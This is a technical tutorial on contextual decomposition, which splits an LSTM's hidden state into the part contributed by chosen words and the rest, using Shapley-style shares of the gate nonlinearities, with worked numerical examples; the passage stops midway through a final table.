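# Contextual decomposition of LSTMs: splitting a hidden state into the part due to chosen words and the rest

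## What does contextual decomposition split, and why are scores for single words not enough?

Contextual decomposition explains individual predictions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Given a sentence and some chosen words from it, the method splits the network's internal state into one vector for what those words contribute by themselves and another for everything else, including any effects of their interaction with the rest of the sentence. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced the method in *Beyond Word Importance* and tried it on sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

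LSTMs were then the standard tool for such work. In 2020, Saphra and Lopez described them in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* as still popular, partly because they can learn from small corpora where transformers (the attention-based design behind today's large language models) cannot. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language work, and most experiments with contextual decomposition date from 2018 to 2020.

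### The LSTM, line by line

A lookup table first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding $x_t$, where $t$ is the word's position. After each word the LSTM holds two vectors: the cell state $c_t$, which is its internal memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at that step. Both start at zero. Six equations update them:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
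$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The sixth equation computes the hidden state from the new cell state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ (constant terms), which are the same at every position. The sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication.

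The forget gate $f_t$ scales each element of the old memory, keeping it when the gate's value is near 1 and erasing it when the value is near 0. The candidate update $g_t$ is new content, positive or negative, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the squashed memory passes into the hidden state. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, notes that intuition about LSTMs usually centres on the fifth line, the cell update, and contextual decomposition starts there too.

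### From hidden state to prediction

After the last word, at position $T$, a classifier multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix $W$. The result is a list of logits, one score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j h_T)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k h_T)}$$

Here $W_j$ is the row of $W$ for class $j$. Everything before the softmax in this last layer is linear, so a hidden state written as a sum gives logits written as a sum. If $h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$, then

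$$W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T.$$

The in-focus part, $\beta$, belongs to the chosen words, and $\gamma$ is the out-of-focus part. Each has its own score for every class. Suppose that in a two-class review model the in-focus part adds 2 to the gap between the positive and negative logits, and the out-of-focus part subtracts 3. The gap is −1, so the probability of "positive" is $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27. The gap is already a sum of two contributions, but there is no obvious way to split the probability into two. This is why Murdoch and colleagues read $W\beta_T$ like a coefficient in logistic regression, the standard linear model for predicting a category.

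The same readout works for a language model, which has one logit for every word that might come next. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, write the logits as $z = D\beta + D\gamma + b$, where $D$ is the output matrix. The output bias $b$ is a separate term because it is the same for every sentence. Saphra and Lopez use the readout to measure how much "either" contributes to making "or" likely in "Either Socrates is mortal or not", where three words separate the two. They put "either" in focus and apply the softmax to its logits alone. This gives a probability distribution without the influence of the other words, so its value for "or" is a different quantity from the probability the model gives to "or".

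Any split of $h_T$ into two summands gives additive logits. The gates make it difficult to find a split in which $\beta$ actually represents the part due to the chosen words.

### Why words interact

When an LSTM reads the third word of "not very good", the candidate update $g_3$ depends on "good", and the input gate $i_3$ depends partly on $h_2$, which carries information about "not very". The cell update multiplies $i_3$ by $g_3$. For example, if "good" produces a candidate value of 0.8 in one element of the memory and the gate is at 0.9, the network stores 0.72. If the earlier "not" has lowered the gate to 0.2, it stores 0.16. The difference of 0.56 can't be assigned to either word alone, because it comes from multiplying a gate value that depends on "not" by a candidate value that depends on "good".

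Forget gates do the same in the other direction, from later words to earlier ones. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, make this plain by substituting the cell update into itself until only the candidates remain:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left( i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t \right) \odot g_j$$

So whatever word $j$ stored passes through the forget gate of every word that follows.

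Much of an LSTM's ability seems to rest on this, judging by experiments in which Levy and colleagues simplified or removed parts of the network. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, their medium-sized LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9 (lower is better). With the candidate $g_t$ reduced to a linear function of the current word, perplexity was slightly better, at 80.5. Without the gates and the memory cell, it rose to 140.9. They also built a version whose gates saw only the current word, so words could interact inside the memory only when a later forget gate scaled earlier content. Its perplexity was 83.3, about the same as the full LSTM's, although in a larger configuration it did worse than the full LSTM (82.9 against 78.8).

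Like multiplication, the sigmoid and tanh mix the contributions of different words. They are nonlinear, so the effect of one term inside them depends on the others, and contextual decomposition needs a way to split their outputs too.

### What a list of word scores misses

"Not very good" is also the example with which Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, illustrate the aim of scoring phrases: "very" strengthens "good" into a very positive phrase, and "not" then turns the whole thing negative. Some invented numbers show why three word scores cannot express this. Suppose a classifier gives these scores (positive logit minus negative logit) when it sees only some of the words, with zeros in place of the rest, and a score of 0 when it sees none:

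| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.5 |
| very | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not very | −0.5 |
| not good | −1.5 |
| very good | +3 |
| not very good | −1 |

Scoring each word alone gives −0.5, 0 and +2, which add up to +1.5, the wrong sign for the phrase. Scoring each word by what its removal changes gives −4 for "not", +0.5 for "very" and −0.5 for "good". These add up to −4, which is too low by 3, and the negative score for "good" makes it look like mild criticism. Neither list includes the +3 for "very good". No other three numbers would work either, because "very" and "good" would have to score 0 and 2 separately but 3 together.

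Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this for five common methods. The methods' scores add up correctly for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves as if it were on the task at hand. Intuitively, one score per feature cannot fully describe how features combine, because three words have only three scores but form seven possible groups, including single words.

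Adding a fixed rule that "not" reverses the sign of what follows would not fix the list, because trained models don't always treat "not" that way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted the internal vectors that trained sentiment models built for short phrases. "Not good" landed among the negative words, but "not bad" also lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Models also differ from one another. *Explaining Explanations*, a 2020 paper on interactions between features, compares two classifiers on "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer called it positive with 98.2% confidence and showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch called it negative with 97.6% confidence, mostly because of negative pairs such as "movie bad". To find out which kind of model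 they have, readers need to see how it scores the words in combination.

*H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, makes the same complaint about methods that report only the marginal effects of individual features.

### The earlier methods

Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with four existing methods. Each of those methods starts by measuring how much a single word mattered to a given output.

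Occlusion, or leave one out, removes a word and measures the change, $S(x) - S(x_{\text{without } i})$, where $S$ is the output of interest. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They found that erasing a word can also help the model. For example, erasing "bonehead" improved its prediction for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review. Occlusion can also blank out a whole phrase, which is an advantage over the other three methods, but the rest of the sentence stays in place. In the table above, blanking "very good" changes the score from −1 to −0.5, so the phrase gets −0.5, although the model gives it +3 on its own.

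Gradient times input, discussed in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), multiplies each input number by the slope of the output with respect to it, $x_i \cdot \partial S / \partial x_i$. A word's score is the sum of these products over its embedding. In a linear model, the products are exactly the inputs' contributions. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a future capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. With 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. The method can fail when the function is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it caused the entire rise in the output.

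Their remedy was integrated gradients. It averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. However, the user has to choose the baseline, which is awkward for text. Murdoch and colleagues settled on a string of full stops after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators.

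The closest ancestor is the cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, which uses the LSTM's own equations. Write $e_j$ for word $j$'s term in the unrolled sum for $c_T$, with all its gates included. Adding the words one at a time, from left to right, gives each of them a coefficient for class $k$:

$$W_k\left(o_T \odot \left[\tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_{j-1})\right]\right)$$

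Neighbouring terms cancel, so the coefficients add up exactly to the logit. (Murdoch and Szlam wrote them as factors of the logit's exponential, which is equivalent.) An exact sum did not solve the problem, because the term for "good" contains $i_3 \odot g_3$, and both factors depend on the hidden state left by "not very". If "not" closes the gate, the resulting loss is counted in the coefficient for "good", with no sign that "not" caused it.

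Murdoch and Szlam used their coefficients to extract short phrases from trained LSTMs, then classified reviews by searching for those phrases. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, this method was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. Some of the gap is surely due to the crude matching rule, which labels a review by the highest-ranked phrase found in it, but the mistakes are still informative. For example, the method counted "gets the job done" as praise in a review that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM classified that review correctly.

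For the three methods that score only single words, Murdoch and colleagues had to score each phrase by adding up the scores of its words. This assumes that the words don't interact, so it can't capture the interactions in question.

### The problem, stated exactly

Take a trained LSTM, a sentence, and any chosen set of its words. At every step $t$, find vectors such that

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

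where $\beta^c_t$ and $\beta_t$ hold the contributions of the words in focus alone, and $\gamma^c_t$ and $\gamma_t$ hold the rest, including products of words in focus with other words. Murdoch and colleagues pose this for an unbroken phrase, but nothing in the equations requires the words to be neighbours. The model must stay as it is, with no retraining and no change to its weights or structure. As Jumelet and colleagues point out, a forward pass through the network is enough.

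The two sums alone do not determine the split. Setting $\beta_t = h_t$ and $\gamma_t = 0$, for example, satisfies the second sum but explains nothing. Two further rules determine the split. One divides each sigmoid and tanh among its inputs, and the other sorts the products that appear when gates multiply.

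## How is a sigmoid or tanh divided among its inputs?

At each step the input gate applies a sigmoid to a sum. With the previous hidden state written as $h_{t-1} = \beta_{t-1} + \gamma_{t-1}$, that sum has four terms:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The term $W_i x_t$ comes from the current word, and $b_i$ is the bias. The other two terms come from earlier steps, one from the in-focus part of the hidden state and one from the out-of-focus part. Contextual decomposition has to give each term a share, $L$, of the gate's value, and the shares should add up to that value. Applying the sigmoid to each term separately doesn't work because the results don't generally add up to the sigmoid of the sum. For example, σ(1) + σ(2) is about 1.61, but σ(3) is about 0.95.

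The forget gate and the candidate update pose the same problem with the same kinds of term. The tanh of the cell state has only two terms, $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$. All of these functions act on each element of a vector separately, so we only need to solve the problem for numbers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Tanh is slightly simpler than the sigmoid because tanh(0) = 0.

### Adding the terms one at a time

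The cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam already contained one solution: add the terms in a fixed order and credit each with the change it makes. With three terms, the credits are

$$\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)$$
$$\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_1)$$
$$\tanh(y_1 + y_2 + y_3) - \tanh(y_1 + y_2)$$

As in the cell decomposition, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves $\tanh(y_1+y_2+y_3) - \tanh(0)$, and tanh(0) is zero. This is a telescoping sum, and for any number of terms it gives

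$$L'_{\tanh}(y_k) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} y_j\Big).$$

The credits depend on the order in which the terms are added. Take $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, so that the output is tanh(3) = 0.995. If $y_1$ is added first, its credit is tanh(1) = 0.762, and $y_2$ receives the remaining 0.233. If $y_2$ is added first, its credit is tanh(2) = 0.964, and $y_1$ receives only 0.031. Changing only the order reduces the credit for $y_1$ by a factor of almost 25. Tanh is steep near zero and flatter further out, so when both terms are positive, each receives more credit if it is added first.

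Murdoch and Szlam had a reason to prefer one order, because their terms belonged to successive words. There is no such reason inside a gate, where the network adds all four terms at once. Even if the terms from earlier steps were placed before the current word, the order of $\beta_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ would remain undecided, because both can hold information from several earlier words.

### Averaging over every order

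Murdoch and colleagues therefore compute the credits for every possible order and take the average. There are $N!$ orders of $N$ terms. Writing $P_\pi(k)$ for the set of terms that come before $y_k$ in order $\pi$, the share is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ \tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) \right].$$

The credits within each order add up to the output, so their averages do too. With two terms there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

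$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

For inputs $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the share of $y_1$ is the average of 0.762 and 0.031, which is 0.396. The share of $y_2$ is the average of 0.233 and 0.964, which is 0.599. The two shares add up to 0.995.

Anyone copying this formula should check the last term. In the appendix of Saphra and Lopez, the sigmoid version ends in $\sigma(y_1)$ where it should end in $\sigma(y_2)$, and Murdoch's dissertation has the same error with tanh. The formula in the original 2018 paper is correct. With the error, the two copies of $\tanh(y_1)$ cancel, so each term gets $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ whatever its size. Inputs of 1 and 2 would get 0.498 each, and so would inputs of 0 and 3.

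### Why the average is a Shapley value

In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its joint earnings when some members earn more together than apart. He imagined the members arriving one by one, credited each with the increase in earnings on arrival, and averaged this credit over all orders of arrival. Here the members are the terms inside the tanh, and the earnings of any group of terms are the tanh of their sum.

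The Shapley value is often written as a sum over groups instead of orders. If $F$ is the set of all $N$ terms and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ earns, then

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \big[ v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before $y_k$. With three terms, $y_k$ comes first in two of the six orders, second in one order after each of the other terms, and last in two. The weights are therefore 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, which match the factors in the documentation for the *attribute* module of diagnnose, a software library by Jumelet and Hupkes. *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition* (Zhang and Nie, 2020) uses a single constant $1/Z$ in place of the weights. That works for two terms, but with three or more the weights have to vary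 with the size of $S$.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total. Terms that have the same effect on every group get the same share. A term that never changes anything gets zero. If two functions are added together, each term's shares add too. These are good reasons to choose the rule, but the proof treats each term as either wholly present or wholly absent. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline, instead increases all the terms together from zero. Applied to this tanh, it divides the output in proportion to the inputs, giving 0.332 and 0.663. These shares also add up to 0.995, so adding up to the total isn't a reason to prefer either rule over the other.

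Murdoch and colleagues describe their shares as an approximation to Shapley values. For a single tanh, averaging over all orders gives the exact Shapley value of each term. The shares are approximate when the players are the words of the sentence and the payoff is the output of the whole network. Computing exact Shapley values would then require running the LSTM on every subset of the words, whereas contextual decomposition divides one small function at a time and passes the results on.

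This greatly reduces the computation, because four terms can be ordered in 24 ways and two terms in 2, however long the sentence is. The diagnnose library can also track every word separately and compute exact shares at each operation, but according to its documentation this quickly becomes infeasible beyond about ten input features. It can instead sample some of the orders at random.

### The same input can have different shares

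The share of a term depends on the other terms in the sum. In the following table $y_1$ is always 1, and only $y_2$ changes:

| $y_2$ | Output, tanh($y_1 + y_2$) | Share of $y_1$ | Share of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.396 | 0.599 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.762 | −0.762 |
| −2 | −0.762 | 0.482 | −1.244 |

When $y_2$ is 2, the tanh is nearly flat at the sum of the two terms, and $y_1$ shares a limited output with a larger term. When $y_2$ is −1, the terms cancel and the output is zero, but both shares are nonzero. This is useful because two strong opposing influences are different from no influence.

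The share of $y_1$ depends on context through the second of its two terms. The first term, $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(y_1)$, is 0.381 in every row. The second is half the change in tanh when $y_1$ is added to $y_2$. This change is greatest when $y_2$ is −0.5, because adding 1 then moves the sum across the steepest part of the curve, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the share reaches 0.843. For very large positive or negative values of $y_2$, the share falls towards 0.381. So the share assigned to the words in focus can change when other words change, which later became a criticism of the method.

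The bottom right number, −1.244, is below −1, although tanh itself never is. This can happen because a share is a difference between values of the function, or an average of such differences, and so can fall outside the function's range. Similarly, a sigmoid gate's value lies between 0 and 1, but one term's share of it can be negative, so a share can't safely be treated as a small gate of its own.

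### The sigmoid's extra half

Replacing tanh with σ in the formula almost works. The intermediate values cancel as before, but the starting point is now σ(0), which is ½ and not zero. The shares therefore add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} L_\sigma(y_k) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For inputs 1 and 2, the shares are 0.151 and 0.301, a total of 0.453 after rounding, but σ(3) is 0.953. The difference of 0.5 is σ(0), the sigmoid gate's value with no input, so it can't be credited to any input.

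If the shares are to add up to the gate, some term has to include the sigmoid's value at zero, ½. The diagnnose library has a setting for which part gets the function's value at zero, and according to its documentation, the contributions won't add up to the output without it. Giving the ½ to the words in focus would be odd, because even a word whose input to the gate was zero would then be credited with ½. It makes more sense to give it to the bias, since both are present whatever the sentence contains.

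### Putting the bias first

When one of the terms is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues average only over the orders in which the bias comes first. They say this improved the results but give no figures. It is also reasonable in principle to measure what the words add to a gate that already has its bias, because the trained network never uses a gate without it.

To derive the shares, let $y_\beta$ be the total input from the words in focus, $y_\gamma$ the input from everything else, and $b$ the bias. Only two orders remain, $b, y_\beta, y_\gamma$ and $b, y_\gamma, y_\beta$. In both of them the bias moves the sigmoid from ½ to $\sigma(b)$. Adding the spare ½ gives the bias $\sigma(b)$ in full, and the other shares are averages over the two orders:

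$$L_\sigma(b) = \sigma(b)$$
$$L_\sigma(y_\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + y_\beta) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + y_\beta + y_\gamma) - \sigma(b + y_\gamma)\big]$$
$$L_\sigma(y_\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + y_\gamma) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + y_\beta + y_\gamma) - \sigma(b + y_\beta)\big]$$

The last two lines add up to $\sigma(b + y_\beta + y_\gamma) - \sigma(b)$, so all three shares add up to the gate's value. Every sigmoid on the right includes $b$, so the shares of $y_\beta$ and $y_\gamma$ are their exact Shapley values in a game where the bias is always present. The candidate update uses the same three lines with tanh in place of σ, and since tanh(0) = 0, there is no extra ½ to assign.

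Released code confirms this reading. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a repository for two later methods, includes a file of contextual decomposition code with Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice. Its function for three terms sets the bias share to the activation of the bias alone, which for a sigmoid is σ(b), including the extra half. The function computes the in-focus share with the formula above, then subtracts both shares from the total to get the out-of-focus share.

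The 2018 paper's equations give the current word its own share, making four terms, but the code adds the word's input to $y_\beta$ or $y_\gamma$ before dividing anything, as do Jumelet and colleagues. This affects the numbers, because Shapley values depend on which inputs count as separate players. If a tanh has three inputs of 1, each gets a third of 0.995, so any two of them together get 0.663. If those two are merged into a single input of 2, their share is only 0.599. The merged version treats all the words in focus as one unit, which seems closer to the question the method is meant to answer.

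Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the bias first. Its fixed position makes its share independent of the size of the other terms, and they argue that it gets too much credit as a result. They average over all the orders instead. An example shows how much can depend on this. Let the bias be 1, the in-focus input 1 and the out-of-focus input 2, and keep the constant ½ separate:

| Term | Input | Share with the bias first | Share over all six orders |
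|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bias | 1 | 0.231 | 0.124 |
| Words in focus | 1 | 0.090 | 0.124 |
| Everything else | 2 | 0.161 | 0.235 |

Both columns add up to σ(4) = 0.982, apart from rounding. The bias and the words in focus have equal inputs, so they get equal shares when the average covers all six orders. With the bias first, the bias gets more than two and a half times as much as the words in focus. Jumelet and colleagues are right that this favours the bias here, and the choice of orders also changed some of the figures in their experiments. But going first can reduce the bias's share when the words' input has the opposite sign to a strong bias. If a gate has a bias of 2 and a single other input of −1, the bias gets 0.381 by going first (again without the ½) and 0.421 if the average covers both orders.

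I would call neither rule the correct one.

Averaging over all orders treats the bias like any other input, while putting it first makes it part of the baseline from which the words' contributions are measured. There is more reason to use all the orders when studying what the biases contribute than when only comparing phrases.

### What "linearising" means here

Murdoch and colleagues call this procedure "linearizing" the activation functions. In calculus, the word usually means replacing a curve with its tangent line, as in a first-order Taylor approximation, which gives very different results. The tangent to tanh at zero has slope 1, so it would assign 1 and 2 to inputs of 1 and 2. These add up to 3, about three times the true output of 0.995. The tangent at the actual sum, 3, has a slope of only 0.0099. The inputs would then get about 0.010 and 0.020, leaving 0.965 of the output assigned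 to neither, which is the same weakness that gradient times input has.

Shares avoid both problems because they use the function's actual values and no slopes. They add up exactly to the function's output, whether the inputs are small or large. They are linear only in the sense that the output becomes a sum, so the products of gates can be multiplied out term by term.

The shares are still nonlinear functions of the inputs, so Jumelet and colleagues found the term "linearizing" slightly confusing. For example, when the inputs double from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, the first share rises from 0.396 to only 0.482, while a linear function would double it to 0.793. They write of "factorised" activation functions instead, which isn't ideal either, since the pieces are added and not multiplied.

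Saphra and Lopez call the shares "linear approximations" and put an approximation sign between a gate and the sum of its shares. Zhang and Nie state that the decomposition keeps the original output value. They are right for a single gate, where the shares sum exactly to the gate's value as long as one term includes the sigmoid's extra ½.

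## How are the two parts carried from one word to the next?

The share formulas divide one gate at one step. To follow a phrase through a whole sentence, contextual decomposition repeats the division at every word and passes four vectors to the next step. These are the in-focus and out-of-focus parts of the cell state, $\beta^c$ and $\gamma^c$, and of the hidden state, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### One step of the recursion

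All four vectors start at zero, because the LSTM's own states do. Let $s_t$ be 1 if word $t$ is in focus and 0 if it isn't. For each word in turn, the method does the following:

1. Add the current word to one side. The forget gate, the input gate and the candidate update ($k = f, i, g$) each get an in-focus input, $u^k_t = V_k \beta_{t-1} + s_t W_k x_t$, and an out-of-focus input, $v^k_t = V_k \gamma_{t-1} + (1 - s_t) W_k x_t$.
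2. Divide each of the three into shares for $u^k_t$, $v^k_t$ and the bias. Write the forget gate's shares as $f^\beta_t$, $f^\gamma_t$ and $f^b_t$, so that $f_t = f^\beta_t + f^\gamma_t + f^b_t$, and do the same for $i_t$ and $g_t$.
3. Put these sums, and $c_{t-1} = \beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1}$, into the cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ and multiply everything out.
4. Sort the resulting products into $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$.
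5. Divide $\tanh(c_t)$ into a share for $\beta^c_t$ and a share for $\gamma^c_t$. There is no bias at this point.
6. Multiply both shares by the whole output gate $o_t$. The results are $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$.

After the last word, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output matrix gives the phrase's score for each class. Some classifiers use the average of all the hidden states instead of the last one. Averaging is linear, so for these the average of the $\beta_t$ replaces $\beta_T$.

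Jumelet and colleagues start their language model from the states it reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, because this worked better than starting from zeros. When they score words, they put these initial states in $\gamma$, since no word in focus has contributed to them.

$\beta$ stays at exactly zero until the first word in focus. Before then, $\beta_{t-1} = 0$ and $s_t = 0$, so the in-focus input to every gate is zero, its share is zero, and every product assigned to $\beta^c_t$ is zero. After the last word in focus, $\beta$ keeps changing. Later forget gates scale what the phrase has stored, and the phrase's part of the hidden state feeds back into the gates and the candidate update, which can add to $\beta^c_t$ even at words that are out of focus.

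### Sorting the products

Step 3 gives 15 products: six from the forget gate (three shares times two parts of the old cell state) and nine from the input gate and the candidate (three shares times three). Murdoch and colleagues count a product as in focus if it contains only in-focus factors, or an in-focus factor and a bias. All other products go to $\gamma^c_t$. The equations in the 2018 paper give the current word its own share, which makes 24 products, but they follow the same rule.

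| Kind of product | Products | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| In focus × in focus | $f^\beta \odot \beta^c$, $i^\beta \odot g^\beta$ | $\beta^c$ |
| In focus × bias | $f^b \odot \beta^c$, $i^\beta \odot g^b$, $i^b \odot g^\beta$ | $\beta^c$ |
| In focus × out of focus | $f^\gamma \odot \beta^c$, $f^\beta \odot \gamma^c$, $i^\beta \odot g^\gamma$, $i^\gamma \odot g^\beta$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Out of focus × out of focus | $f^\gamma \odot \gamma^c$, $i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma$ | $\gamma^c$ |
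| Out of focus × bias | $f^b \odot \gamma^c$, $i^\gamma \odot g^b$, $i^b \odot g^\gamma$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Bias × bias | $i^b \odot g^b$ | $\gamma^c$ in the 2018 paper; in later versions, $\beta^c$ if the current word is in focus |

(The shares in the table belong to step $t$, and the cell state's parts to step $t-1$.)

The second row matters because the forget gate's bias share includes the sigmoid's extra ½. If products with the bias didn't count toward the phrase's part, a phrase's memory would last only to the extent that the phrase's own contribution to the forget gate kept it open.

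Because of this row, each later word multiplies the in-focus memory by the forget gate's default value, plus or minus whatever the phrase itself adds to the gate. The bias comes first in every order, so the default is $\sigma(b_f)$. Suppose it is 0.73, the phrase has no effect on the gate, and the other words bring the gate to 0.99. After ten words the network has kept 90% of what the phrase stored, but only about 4% of the original amount is still in $\beta^c$. The other 86% has moved to $\gamma^c$ through the product $f^\gamma \odot \beta^c$. Jumelet and colleagues changed the sorting rule partly because of losses like this one.

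The last row of the table is the only product with no word in it. With the bias first, it equals $\sigma(b_i) \odot \tanh(b_g)$, the same constant at every step. That is a reason to leave it out of the phrase's contribution, but the in-focus part then isn't the whole output even when every word is in focus. For example, an LSTM with a single unit, all weights equal to 1, a candidate bias of 0.5 and no other biases has a cell state of 0.662 after reading one word with input 1. With that word in focus, the 2018 rule gives $\beta^c$ = 0.431 and $\gamma^c$ = 0.231, so over a third of the cell state counts as out of focus.

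Later versions avoid this by putting the bias product in $\beta^c$ when the current word is in focus, a change that Jumelet and colleagues credit to Singh and colleagues. If the whole sentence is in focus, every out-of-focus share is then zero, so $\gamma$ is zero and $\beta_T$ equals the hidden state. However, a phrase's score now includes the constant once for every word in the phrase, whatever the words are. That seems acceptable to me, since the network adds the constant once per word, but it makes scores for phrases of different lengths a little harder to compare.

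### The general formula

Collecting the rows of the table, with the later treatment of the bias product, gives the update for any word, in focus or not:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta_t + f^b_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta_t \odot (g^\beta_t + g^b_t) + i^b_t \odot g^\beta_t + s_t\, i^b_t \odot g^b_t$$

$$\gamma^c_t = f^\gamma_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1} + i^\gamma_t \odot g_t + (i^\beta_t + i^b_t) \odot g^\gamma_t + (1 - s_t)\, i^b_t \odot g^b_t$$

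The 2018 rule omits the last term of the first line and has 1 in place of $(1 - s_t)$ in the second. Under both rules, the two lines add up to $f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The forget-gate terms combine to $f_t \odot (\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1})$, and the other terms include the product of each input-gate share with each candidate share exactly once.

The hidden state follows from steps 5 and 6:

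$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

### A worked example

The smallest useful example is a one-unit LSTM that reads two words. Let every weight be 1 and every bias 0, and let the words be the inputs 1 and −1. Every gate then receives the same number, $x_t + h_{t-1}$. (The figures below come from unrounded values, so some sums are off by one in the last digit.)

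At the first word this number is 1. The three sigmoid gates equal σ(1) = 0.731 and the candidate is tanh(1) = 0.762, so

$$c_1 = 0.731 \times 0.762 = 0.557, \qquad h_1 = 0.731 \times \tanh(0.557) = 0.370.$$

At the second word, the gates receive −1 + 0.370 = −0.630. The sigmoid gates fall to 0.347 and the candidate is −0.558. The network keeps 0.347 × 0.557 = 0.1934 of its old memory and adds 0.347 × (−0.558) = −0.1940. The two terms almost cancel, leaving $c_2 = -0.0005$ and $h_2 = -0.0002$.

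Judging by the output alone, the network might as well have read nothing. To see what each word contributed, put the first one in focus. Nothing else has happened yet at step one, so everything is in focus: $\beta^c_1 = 0.557$, $\beta_1 = 0.370$, and both out-of-focus parts are zero. At step two, the in-focus input to each gate is 0.370, from the first word by way of the hidden state, and the out-of-focus input is −1. The share formulas give:

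| At step two | Share of word one | Share of word two | Share of the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sigmoid gate | 0.085 | −0.238 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| Candidate update | 0.278 | −0.837 | 0 | −0.558 |

The old memory came entirely from word one, and the candidate has no bias share, so only nine products are nonzero. Their values don't depend on which word is in focus. Only the sorting does:

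| Product at step two | Value | Word one in focus | Word two in focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate (word one) × old memory | 0.047 | $\beta^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
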